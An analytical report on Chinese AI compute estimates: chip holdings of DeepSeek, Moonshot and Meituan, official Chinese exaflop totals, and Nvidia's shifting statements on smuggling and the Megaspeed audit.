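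If the Ascends are separate, the deliveries need explaining, because Chinese companies had almost no legal way to import Nvidia's AI chips in bulk between late March and late May 2026. Beijing had banned the H20, and hardly any H200s had reached the mainland even by July. DeepSeek might have bought used chips from another Chinese company, rented capacity abroad and counted it as its own, or bought from smugglers. The transcript would then be awkward for DeepSeek, even though Liang never mentions Blackwells in the figures attributed to him.

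In the published parts, Liang also says that American labs started earlier and had "more capital and more cards", but that neither money nor cards limits how fast DeepSeek can expand. He was answering a question about whether DeepSeek would invest more in post-training, and was talking mainly about labelling data. A month earlier, DeepSeek had told customers that a shortage of compute was limiting its service. Someone could quote the first statement to argue that DeepSeek had plenty of chips, or the second to argue that it had too few, but either would mislead without its context.

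### How much is known about DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek's ownership of A100s and H800s is among the best-established facts in this field. The company has admitted it, Nvidia's records support the claim about H800s, and the arithmetic for V3's training is consistent with it. Parts of V4's software also clearly run on Ascend chips.

DeepSeek very likely trained V4 mainly on Nvidia chips, and it likely had well over 2,048 of them by then. The official's claim, the earlier report and the 4-bit detail make it perhaps more likely than not that DeepSeek used some Blackwells, but each has an innocent explanation or an undisclosed source. ChinaTalk, which assumes that other Chinese labs smuggle chips, describes DeepSeek as limited to old Hoppers.

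Nobody outside DeepSeek and perhaps a few governments knows how many Blackwells it had, if any, or whether it used them for V4's main training run or only for some experiments. An analyst who needs a total for spring 2026 can use the leaked figure of 20,000 as a tentative middle value, with wide margins either way. The 2,048 H800s are a minimum for late 2024.

### Washington's accusation against Moonshot

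In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest model that anyone could download and run. Within about a week, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of using forbidden chips. He wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

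Kratsios made the accusation under his own name, unlike the official who accused DeepSeek, but his quoted words include no chip count, dates or source. They also combine two accusations with different legal consequences. Buying GB300 servers without a licence would have broken US rules. Renting time on someone else's GB300s in Thailand was generally legal in July, unless the supplier had needed a licence to put them there. Kratsios said that Moonshot had broken the rules, but not which act he meant.

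According to the headline of Stan's article, Moonshot used banned chips for K3. Kratsios's statement about the chips was weaker, since he said "likely" and referred to the company's models in general. He named K3 in a separate accusation, that Moonshot had trained it on an American model's outputs. As with V4 and Huawei, most people read a more definite version than the original.

Other reporting supports the claim that Moonshot had access to Blackwell chips. The Next Web reported that a person familiar with the company confirmed it had a channel to Blackwells through Southeast Asia, but didn't say whether it was renting or buying. Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, wrote that Moonshot wanted more of them for its next model, which would be much larger than K3. According to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to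 Access Nvidia Chips*, Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal in November for Blackwell access at a data centre in Indonesia, days after the US announced its rule on remote access. Given the timing, Moonshot was probably trying to comply with the rule, at least for that deal. This makes renting the more natural reading of the Thai claim, though a company can rent legally in one country and buy illegally in another.

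### Alibaba's 20,000 chips

The largest figure in the Moonshot case came from Bloomberg's reporting in late July. According to The Next Web's summary, Moonshot had trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips from the cloud business of Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors. Several people said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s and declined to say what the chips were, but it did not deny the figure of 20,000.

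Alibaba could have rejected the whole story but rejected only one detail, so the arrangement probably exists at about the reported size. That detail matters because 20,000 H20s would be 3,000 H100e, while 20,000 B200s would be about 50,000. But the denial might not change the estimate, because an H800 has the same rated speed as an H200. If Alibaba had supplied H800s that it bought legally in 2023, its denial would be true and the cluster would still count as 20,000 H100e.

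Alibaba had good reason to care about the label, because 20,000 H200s on the Chinese mainland in July would have been hard to reconcile with the "very small quantity" that the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler described to Congress. There would be no conflict if the chips were abroad, and The Next Web reports that their location is unclear. Chinese cloud companies have sometimes used restricted chips that foreign firms own overseas and leased the capacity to customers in China. If Alibaba did this, Moonshot could truthfully have described itself as a customer of a Chinese cloud provider.

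### Thirty-two servers in Qingyang

In November, Bloomberg reported on financing documents that the parties to a server rental had apparently prepared for a loan (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). According to the documents, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, another Blackwell model. The servers were in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China. The rent was 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million a server, which Bloomberg estimated was roughly 350% more than the going rate in the US.

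The owner was Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a distributor of DJI drones. It had borrowed 200 million yuan from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank to buy the servers, and had pledged the machines and the Moonshot contract as security. It bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, including Maotai. It is unclear how the drinks company got them, and Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had a US export licence.

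Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it had no business relationship with the servers' owner and neither joined nor approved the financing. Nvidia and Super Micro said they did not deal with the firms involved.

Loan documents are usually better evidence than statements to the press, because the people who write them aren't trying to influence an argument about export controls. But Lingmeixin, a drone distributor seeking 200 million yuan from a bank, would look far more creditworthy with a famous AI lab as its tenant, especially at a high rent. It could have exaggerated a tentative conversation or made the contract up. Moonshot also had a strong motive to deny a genuine contract, because it planned to sell shares in Hong Kong in early 2027.

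Moonshot's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked for comment. The removal doesn't show whether the entry was true, since someone could have been correcting an error or hiding a fact. The evidence that the servers exist is stronger than the evidence of Moonshot's role, because a bank had accepted them as collateral.

Even if the documents are entirely accurate, they don't show how Moonshot trained K3, because the rental deal dates from August and the company had released the model in July. The quantity is also small. At the usual eight chips per server, 32 servers hold 256 B300s. If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, like a B200, that is around 640 H100e, or 3% of the Alibaba cluster if the cluster's chips were H200s or H800s. The documents are much more relevant to whether Moonshot used Blackwells inside China than to how much compute it had.

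### How much is known about Moonshot's chips

Much less is known for certain about Moonshot than about DeepSeek, because Moonshot has confirmed almost nothing. The best-supported fact is the cluster of about 20,000 Nvidia chips, which Bloomberg's sources described and Alibaba chose not to deny. Moonshot also very likely had some access to Blackwells in Southeast Asia. The cancelled Indonesian deal supports this, as do accounts from Kratsios and from a person familiar with the company, although those two accounts may share a source.

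The claim that Moonshot bought Blackwells rests on Kratsios's statement. The Qingyang documents, if accurate, show Moonshot renting Blackwells inside China, which makes the purchase somewhat more plausible but doesn't confirm it. It is unknown which chips Alibaba supplied, where they are, or whether any Blackwells were used to train K3. A reasonable central guess for the compute behind K3 is 20,000 H100e, because that figure holds whether the chips were H200s or H800s, but the true figure could be several times lower if they were H20s.

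The November rule on remote access may produce better records, because it requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). If Moonshot still rents Blackwells in Thailand, a supplier should now have its name on file, unless another company is renting them on its behalf.

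## When do Chinese sources overstate compute?

Chinese labs say little about their Nvidia chips, but Chinese officials hold press conferences about the country's total compute. In October 2026 Xie Cun of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced that "intelligent computing power", the official term for AI compute, had reached 2,592 exaflops by the end of September. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The total was 146% higher than a year earlier, according to *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026).

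China's official compute totals are close to the best outside estimates, and one of them looks too low, even though the officials who announce them gain from high numbers. This is evidence against discounting the totals as propaganda.

### Who gains from a high figure

MIIT reports progress against targets it sets itself. Its latest five-year plan aims for 9,800 exaflops by 2030 (Ma 2026, *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030*), nearly four times the September total.

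Local governments compete for investment and for standing with the central government. The Jiangsu provincial government advertises in *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) that the province ranks second nationally on a computing power index. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, aims to become the "world's computing valley", and Lian (2026) reports that it sets aside 128 million yuan a year to support the industry.

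Guizhou province published enough detail to roughly check its compute claim against its spending. Its total computing power passed 150 exaflops in 2025, nearly triple the 2024 figure, and investment in computing facilities exceeded $3.14 billion, according to China Daily (2026). If Guizhou counts at 16 bits, it added about 100,000 H100e for about $31,000 each. That is less than an H100 cost at release, so the budget looks too small to cover the chips, let alone the buildings and power supply. The mismatch could have an innocent explanation. Companies may have moved in chips they bought earlier, the investment figure may leave out some equipment, or the province may count at a lower precision, which would inflate the total.

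Subsidies also give data-centre operators a reason to misdescribe their chips. According to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), some provinces reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for large facilities that use domestic chips, and new guidelines require government-supported data centres to use only domestic chips. An operator with both domestic and foreign chips would therefore want to exaggerate the domestic share, even if it reported its total honestly.

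Companies that sell hardware want buyers and investors to expect growth. Inspur, which makes AI servers, publishes forecasts of China's compute with the market research firm IDC. In the latest, they predict that AI agents will push demand to new highs, according to China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026). At a Shanghai trade show in July 2026, the computer maker Sugon exhibited what China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) called the first domestically produced AI cluster of 100,000 cards. The number of cards is a poor measure of compute because cards differ in speed. The cluster would come to 34,000 H100e if its cards were as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910B, or 77,000 if they were as fast as the 910C.

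Chipmakers selling shares have an even stronger motive to exaggerate, but they also face more questions. When the chip designer Enflame applied to list in Shanghai, the exchange sent it a list of queries, beginning with its products and competitors. Enflame's bank, lawyers and accountants all worked on the reply, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市申请文件的审核问询函之回复报告* (2026). Figures in such a document, like those in a Hong Kong prospectus, deserve more trust than figures on an exhibition stand.

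AI labs can please Beijing by praising domestic chips, and how strong those chips look depends on whether they are compared on inference or training. In the leaked DeepSeek transcript, Liang Wenfeng reportedly equates the company's 16,000 Ascends with about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimate that this four-to-one ratio is about right for inference. For training, they estimate that it takes eight to ten Ascends to match one Nvidia GB300, which would make the 16,000 Ascends equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 Nvidia chips. Applying the inference ratio to training would therefore at least double the Ascends' estimated capability.

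### Who gains from pleading shortage

A lab whose model trails those of its American rivals would rather blame a lack of chips than a lack of talent. Pointing to a shortage also helps it ask for public money. Hohhot's annual fund, for example, includes 50 million yuan for vouchers that subsidise computing.

Boasting about domestic chips can help the campaign against US export controls by suggesting that the controls have failed. A Chinese company can also complain of a shortage and say that the controls unfairly harm its customers, but their American supporters will take that complaint as proof that the controls work.

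The shortage is probably real for the best chips. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions, and if the Qingyang loan documents are genuine, it agreed to pay several times the American rent for Blackwell servers. Yet China also has idle capacity. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, wrote in its *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that use varies widely between AI data centres, and singled out those led by local governments for improvement. Five months later, its *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) described the mismatch between supply and demand as a growing constraint on the industry. A lab can truthfully complain that it has too few chips while a provincial data centre is half idle, because the data centre may have slow chips or software that the lab can't easily use.

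### Testing the 788 exaflops

In August 2025 an MIIT vice-minister announced that China had 788 exaflops of AI compute at the end of June, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). CAICT specifies that this is a 16-bit figure. An H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops at 16 bits, and an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops, so the conversion is:

788 exaflops = 788,000 petaflops

788,000 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 800,000 H100e

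H100e normally uses 8-bit speeds, but the conversion still works for chips that, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. It would fail if operators reported manufacturers' advertised speeds instead of dense ones, which could double the total. None of the official statements rules this out.

MIIT's figure doesn't look inflated. In ChinaTalk's count, legally imported Nvidia chips and Ascend 910Bs come to about 640,000 H100e. Some of those may have arrived after June 2025, but that total excludes 910Cs and smuggled chips. Adding half of the 910Cs would bring it to about 890,000. MIIT's figure was probably somewhat low, perhaps because the ministry had not yet counted everything that private companies owned.

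The vice-minister gave the total in the same sentence as the number of server racks in data centres "in use". That suggests he was counting completed facilities, though the wording is ambiguous. "In use" means only that a data centre is open, so the total includes idle chips. A measure of the stock of compute should include them, but it doesn't measure how much computing was done.

Counting unfinished capacity is a more serious concern. CAICT's report puts Shenzhen's compute "built and under construction" at more than 62 exaflops in March 2025. If MIIT adds up local figures of that kind, the national total includes chips that nobody has installed, but there is no public evidence that MIIT does this.

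### The 1,882 exaflops and the "dark pool"

The next widely quoted total came on 21 April 2026, when MIIT vice-minister Zhang Yunming told a press conference that capacity had reached 1,882 exaflops by the end of March. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) does not give the numerical precision or define capacity.

A week later, officials supplied some of the missing details. According to CGTN (2026), the total was a 16-bit figure, and a national platform for monitoring and allocating compute had connected about 72% of it. The total converts to 1.9 million H100e and the connected part to about 1.4 million. The lower number is a reasonable floor for installed hardware, since the platform can hardly monitor chips that aren't there, but it doesn't measure how many chips are in use.

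The South China Morning Post interpreted the announcement far more dramatically, in an article that The Star republished as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). The "current estimates" were China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. The article acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable. Chinese institutions have stopped submitting their most advanced machines to the Top500, and the list has never been a full count of company data centres.

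The Top500 also measures 64-bit arithmetic, which is much slower. The newspaper estimated that 1,882 exaflops would be 120 to 230 in 64-bit terms, so precision alone explains a factor of 8 to 16 in the supposed gap. This adjustment is rough because the ratio varies by chip. The processor in LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that Dongarra (2026) describes, is only four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64.

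ChinaTalk's estimate is a much better comparison. It puts the compute inside China at about 1.8 million H100e, after subtracting remote access, and relies largely on sales, customs and production data rather than official totals. The dates may not match exactly, and errors may cancel out. For instance, operators might hide smuggled chips from the ministry, while the ministry counts weak cards that ChinaTalk ignores. Still, halving the official figure on the assumption that Beijing exaggerates would have given a number much further from ChinaTalk's.

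### The growth rate is less reliable than the total

The official series looks odd in date order. The September 2025 figure below is calculated backwards from the 146% growth that Xie announced. The end-2025 figure comes from the National Data Administration, via CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). All conversions assume 16-bit speeds.

| End of month | Exaflops | H100e |
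|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | 1.1 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

The total rose by about 540,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, while Beijing was blocking Nvidia's H20. That increase is more than the compute of all the Ascend 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count. Operators may have switched on chips they had bought earlier, but part of the rise probably came from officials finding more of the existing compute, or from two agencies counting differently.

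Regional data are strong evidence of a change in method. According to CAICT, the eight national computing hubs had 215.5 exaflops in early 2025, of which 80.8%, or about 174 exaflops, was AI compute. A year later, CGTN reported that the hubs held more than 80% of the national total, or over 1,500 exaflops. AI compute in the hubs can't have grown almost ninefold in a year while the national total less than tripled, so officials must have changed what they counted as a hub, how they measured its compute, or both.

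Older figures fit even less well. In 2023 the government set a target of 300 exaflops for all computing, including ordinary servers, by 2025. MIIT put the total at 197 exaflops at the time, according to the Taipei Times (2023). AI compute alone reached 1,590 exaflops by the end of 2025, about five times the target for all computing, and governments don't usually beat their targets by that much.

IDC and Inspur's figures offer a partial cross-check. Gu reported that they estimated 725.3 exaflops for 2024, up 74.1% from 2023, and forecast 1,037.3 for 2025. CAICT cites a separate IDC figure of more than 2.7 million accelerator cards sold in China in 2024. Dividing that year's increase of about 309 exaflops among those cards gives about 0.12 H100e each, slightly less than an H20, which is believable for a market with many cheap cards. IDC's figures are therefore consistent with each other, but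 this isn't independent confirmation because they come from the same firm. The 2025 forecast turned out to be a third lower than the official total, even though Inspur had an interest in a high forecast.

The September 2026 figure needs the most caution. It implies an increase of 720,000 H100e in six months, even though very few H200s had reached the mainland. Domestic factories and smugglers would have had to supply nearly all of the increase, unless the officials widened their count again.

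### Could Meituan have trained LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips?

Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, released LongCat-2.0 in June 2026 and said it had trained the model entirely on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that would please Beijing greatly. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* quotes a statement in which the company presented the model as proof that it could now train large models on domestic clusters.

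Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model's documentation, gives 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for each token, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. By the same rule of thumb as for DeepSeek's models:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Whether 50,000 chips could do that in a reasonable time depends on the chip, which Meituan did not name. It did say that each accelerator had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham infer something like the Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes. xyzlabs reports in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* that others suspect the 910C, but that chip has 128 gigabytes, more than an H800.

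Both guesses could be right. A 910C has two processor dies with 64 gigabytes of memory each, so Meituan may have counted every die as an accelerator, much as Jensen Huang counted each Blackwell twice on his slide. The cluster's compute is similar either way, at about 17,000 H100e for 50,000 910Bs or about 19,000 for 25,000 910Cs.

At 0.34 H100e, a 910B performs roughly 336 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume that the chips achieved 30% of their peak speed, which gives:

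50,000 × 336 trillion × 0.30 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

1.0 × 10²⁵ ÷ 5.0 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 2.0 million seconds, or about 23 days

Large clusters also lose time to breakdowns and restarts. If the chips made progress 40% to 75% of the time, the range Tech Buzz China and Cunningham consider, the run would have lasted 31 to 58 days. Their central estimate is 33 days. Meituan's technical blog gives the duration as "more than a month", according to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026). With 50,000 complete 910Cs, the run should have taken only two to four weeks, so the stated duration fits the slower chips better.

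The 30% figure is the weakest input. Huawei reported it for a carefully tuned run on about 6,000 Ascends, and keeping 50,000 chips synchronized is harder. At 15%, the run would have taken two to four months, which is still possible but a poor match for "more than a month".

Meituan also says it never had to roll the training back to an earlier point. The Shantou government's list of official research goals, *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, includes a platform that can train stably on 10,000 cards for at least 30 days by 2026. Meituan's claim is ambitious by comparison, since it says it did this with five times as many cards.

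So the claim is feasible, but that only means that the numbers, nearly all of which Meituan supplied, are consistent with each other and with what Ascends can do. About 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak could have done the same computation in 29 days, and the finished model would not reliably show which chips had trained it. Meituan has not published exactly how long training took, the speed its chips achieved or how often they failed, and no outsider has inspected the cluster.

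Press reports add little independent support. GMT8 Press reported a figure of 50,000 to 60,000 cards two months before the release, but its unnamed sources may well have got that figure from Meituan.

The engineering details are better evidence. Meituan described memory as the main bottleneck and explained several unusual design choices that work around it. These details would have taken a lot of work to invent if the model had really run on Nvidia chips. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) also describes training an earlier Meituan model on "tens of thousands of accelerators", so the company had experience with big clusters. Meituan's claim is probably true, but the 50,000 chips account for only about 1% of the compute in the official total for March 2026. They also provide less compute than the 20,000 H100e that Moonshot may have rented from Alibaba.

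## What does Nvidia gain from its account of China?

Nvidia designed most of the foreign chips in Chinese data centres, and it holds sales records and inspection reports that outsiders can't see. It also has a lot of money at stake. The company gains if people believe that few of its chips reach China illegally, which would lower an estimate of Chinese compute. It also gains if they believe that Chinese chipmakers are strong enough to make export controls pointless, which would raise the estimate. An analyst therefore can't correct for Nvidia's bias by moving every figure in the same direction.

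### What Nvidia has at stake

Nvidia's most obvious interest is in getting licences to sell to China. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion and lamented that American companies were almost entirely shut out of it, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). When Washington required a licence for the H20 chip that April, Nvidia wrote down $4.5 billion. A supply-chain professor told Fortune (2025) that the chip "doesn't really fit anywhere else" without expensive changes. Officials who think Nvidia's chips leak into China have a reason to refuse further licences.

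A high smuggling figure would also strengthen the case for making Nvidia track its chips after sale. The company has built its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, that helps verify where a chip is. Huang told senators that some customers or countries might not accept it (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A legal duty to track every chip could therefore reduce Nvidia's sales.

Nvidia also has to protect itself from liability, which under export law often depends on what the seller knew. If Nvidia said publicly that it suspected a customer of diverting chips, any later sale to that customer would be much harder to defend.

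Investors care about Nvidia's exposure to export controls. Nvidia's annual report warns that export-control violations could bring fines, criminal sanctions and prohibitions on doing business, as Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a letter to the company (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Tighter enforcement could also cut revenue if, as a short seller with a financial interest in the claim alleges, Chinese demand lies behind many of Nvidia's sales in Southeast Asia.

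Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, ran a $10 million campaign for chip exports to China. If that second-hand figure is right, the campaign cost one five-thousandth of what Huang says the Chinese market is worth. The lobbying disclosures that US law requires would be a better source for the figure. Warren told the Senate Banking Committee that Huang had also lobbied successfully against export restrictions in the 2025 defence bill, and that Nvidia had pledged $25 million towards President Trump's ballroom.

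### From "no evidence" to "regretfully"

On 17 May 2025, Huang told Bloomberg in Taipei that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025) reports the two reasons he gave. The first was that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack. The second was that customers "monitor themselves very carefully" because they want to keep buying.

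Some evidence was already public. In December 2024 The Information reported that the Commerce Department wanted Nvidia to find out how its products had reached China, and that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to check on customers in Southeast Asia. Five people involved in smuggling said they had evaded Supermicro's recent inspections, according to OODA Loop's *US prompts Nvidia probe into how chips ended up in China*. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Singapore was investigating a suspected fraud involving servers that a minister thought might contain Nvidia chips. Malaysia was reportedly tracking Nvidia chips under American pressure (Lim, 2025, *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips*).

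All of this came from anonymous accounts and unfinished investigations, so it wasn't proof. If Huang meant that nobody had proved to Nvidia that diversion had occurred, he may have been right, but most listeners would have understood him to mean that it wasn't happening. A claim of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the search behind it, and Huang cited the customers' self-monitoring rather than a search by Nvidia.

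His point about weight applied to only one product. In July 2025 the Financial Times described a black market in which the B200 was the most widely available Nvidia chip. Dealers sold it in racks "about the size of a large suitcase", at a premium of around 50%, according to PC Gamer. Smugglers can ship even a two-ton system as ordinary freight under a false description.

Huang repeated his claim of "no evidence" on 20 November 2025. That day, the Justice Department announced the arrests of US citizens and Chinese nationals over exports of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Less than three weeks later, it announced that it had shut down a network that had exported or tried to export $160 million of H100s and H200s. Arrests and charges can turn out to be mistaken, but they are still evidence, so after those announcements the claim was no longer defensible even on a narrow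 reading.

After the Supermicro indictment of March 2026, Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled the officials who granted Nvidia's export licences (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026). In her own letter on 1 June, Warren asked Teter and the head of Nvidia's audit committee what records the committee had received to support the "no evidence" claim. That was the right question to ask, even though Warren stands to gain politically from catching Nvidia in a falsehood.

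Later that month, Huang told shareholders that data centres built with smuggled chips were unworkable, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (Stan, 2026). That is a different claim, because it could be true even if chips are being smuggled. The black-market premium counts against it, since buyers would not keep paying 50% extra for machines they couldn't run.

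Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that, "regretfully," he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". In the transcript published in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), he says the leaks happen after Nvidia has sold its chips to the companies that build computers. When Warren accused him of misleading the public, he replied, "It was not a lie", and said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But his statement in May 2025 had covered "any" diversion, by Megaspeed or anyone else.

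The admission is more credible than the denials because it weakens Nvidia's case for licences and against tracking. But it adds little to an estimate, because it came without a number and prosecutors had by then made outright denial nearly impossible. Epoch AI had already counted allegations covering almost 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025.

Huang made a narrower claim in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He wrote that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or would do so. Because this claim is about what Nvidia believed, it would be true even if a customer had sent all its chips to Shanghai, as long as Nvidia hadn't suspected it at the time of the sale.

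### A market share of zero

Huang said in an interview on 30 April 2026 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero". This was about right for new, legal sales to the mainland. Beijing had banned the H20, and hardly any H200s had arrived.

Nvidia's account became less accurate over the summer, when ByteDance and Tencent began to receive H200s. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* gave a reported figure of 75,000 licensed units for ten Chinese companies. Fewer seem to have reached the mainland. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates about 40,000 since December 2025, roughly 2% of the compute that ChinaTalk counts inside China. In November, Nvidia itself brought the figure back towards zero by ending H200 sales to China.

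The larger danger is that readers will take the claim to mean that Chinese companies no longer have or use Nvidia chips. Market share measures only current sales, so it leaves out chips bought earlier. In ChinaTalk's count, legally imported Nvidia chips alone make up around a quarter of the compute inside China, and smuggled chips raise Nvidia's share of that compute further.

Nvidia's accounts can't fill these gaps, because the company sells most of its data-centre chips to server makers and other intermediaries, and for years it sorted revenue by the direct customer's billing location. Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer buys chips from Nvidia, builds them into servers and ships those to a data centre in Malaysia, which rents them to Alibaba. Under that method, the sale would count as Taiwanese, even if someone later moved the servers to Shanghai. Nvidia's reported China revenue would therefore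 exclude the sale, although a Chinese company was using the chips.

Billing data can also overstate smuggling. Many companies centralise their invoices in Singapore, so large sales billed there aren't evidence of smuggling without supporting shipping records.

Claiming a zero share of the Chinese market helps Nvidia argue that export controls have handed that market to Huawei. It can also reassure investors that the company has no Chinese revenue left to lose. Both uses depend on the audience ignoring Chinese demand that reaches Nvidia through other countries.

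### The Megaspeed audit

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that leased Nvidia chips to Alibaba, is a rare case where Nvidia's statements can be checked against other records. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner in November 2023, four days after Megaspeed changed owners, according to Thairath. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash.

By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, more than half of them Blackwells, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. These figures come from Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, summarised in Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). Grunewald writes that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, but not the other 50,000.

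By then, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* had publicly raised the question, in October, of whether Megaspeed was a route for banned chips. Nvidia's answers changed over the following year. The table compares them with other evidence, some of it from Bloomberg's later work as reported in Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*.

| Date | Nvidia's statement | Source of the statement | Other evidence |
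|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A visit "found no evidence of diversion" | The New York Times | Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June |
| Mid-November 2025 | The chips "are where they are supposed to be" | Cryptopolitan | Customs records showed about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia had located |
| Mid-December 2025 | Nvidia had identified "substantially" all of the products | Cryptopolitan | Nvidia would not say how many it had found in warehouses |
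| November 2026 | Nvidia "counted every one" | Grunewald | Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's hardware |

Stanciuc describes the missing 50,000 chips as a shortfall in the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, so they may not be chips that inspectors looked for and couldn't find. If Nvidia's list was incomplete, it could have accounted for every chip on the list and honestly reported no problems.

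The number of Blackwells also suggests that the 86,000 included chips that inspectors did not see running. Fewer than 68,000 of the 136,000 imports were older models, so the 86,000 must have included at least 18,000 Blackwells. But Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. The others must have been in boxes or warehouses, unless Nvidia was counting from sales records.

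Timing could account for part of the gap. Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. If they arrived after Nvidia took inventory, about 32,000 remain unexplained.

That shipment is also awkward for Nvidia because it says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, though a server maker might have delivered chips it had bought before then. Nvidia says that since the ban it has sent only parts and replacement components, with the Commerce Department's permission.

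Nvidia has also given more than one account of why it stopped selling to Megaspeed. Huang testified that teams visiting Megaspeed's Malaysian sites had found nothing to support the diversion claims, but that some equipment was still in boxes. Teter halted shipments on learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of them, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). But Stanciuc reports that in a call in about August 2026, Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had dropped Megaspeed because of bad publicity around Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. And in November 2025, five months after it later said it had cut Megaspeed off, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the government whether it needed to do so and had heard that it did not.

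These accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can have several reasons for one decision. But if Huang's testimony is right, Nvidia knew by June 2025 that its inspectors had not seen everything, and in October 2025 its spokesman still cited inspections as reassurance.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to want Megaspeed cleared. Megaspeed reportedly bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, and US officials have investigated whether it helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia has said it found no evidence that the chips were diverted. A finding that they were could cost Nvidia sales and strengthen the case for tighter controls.

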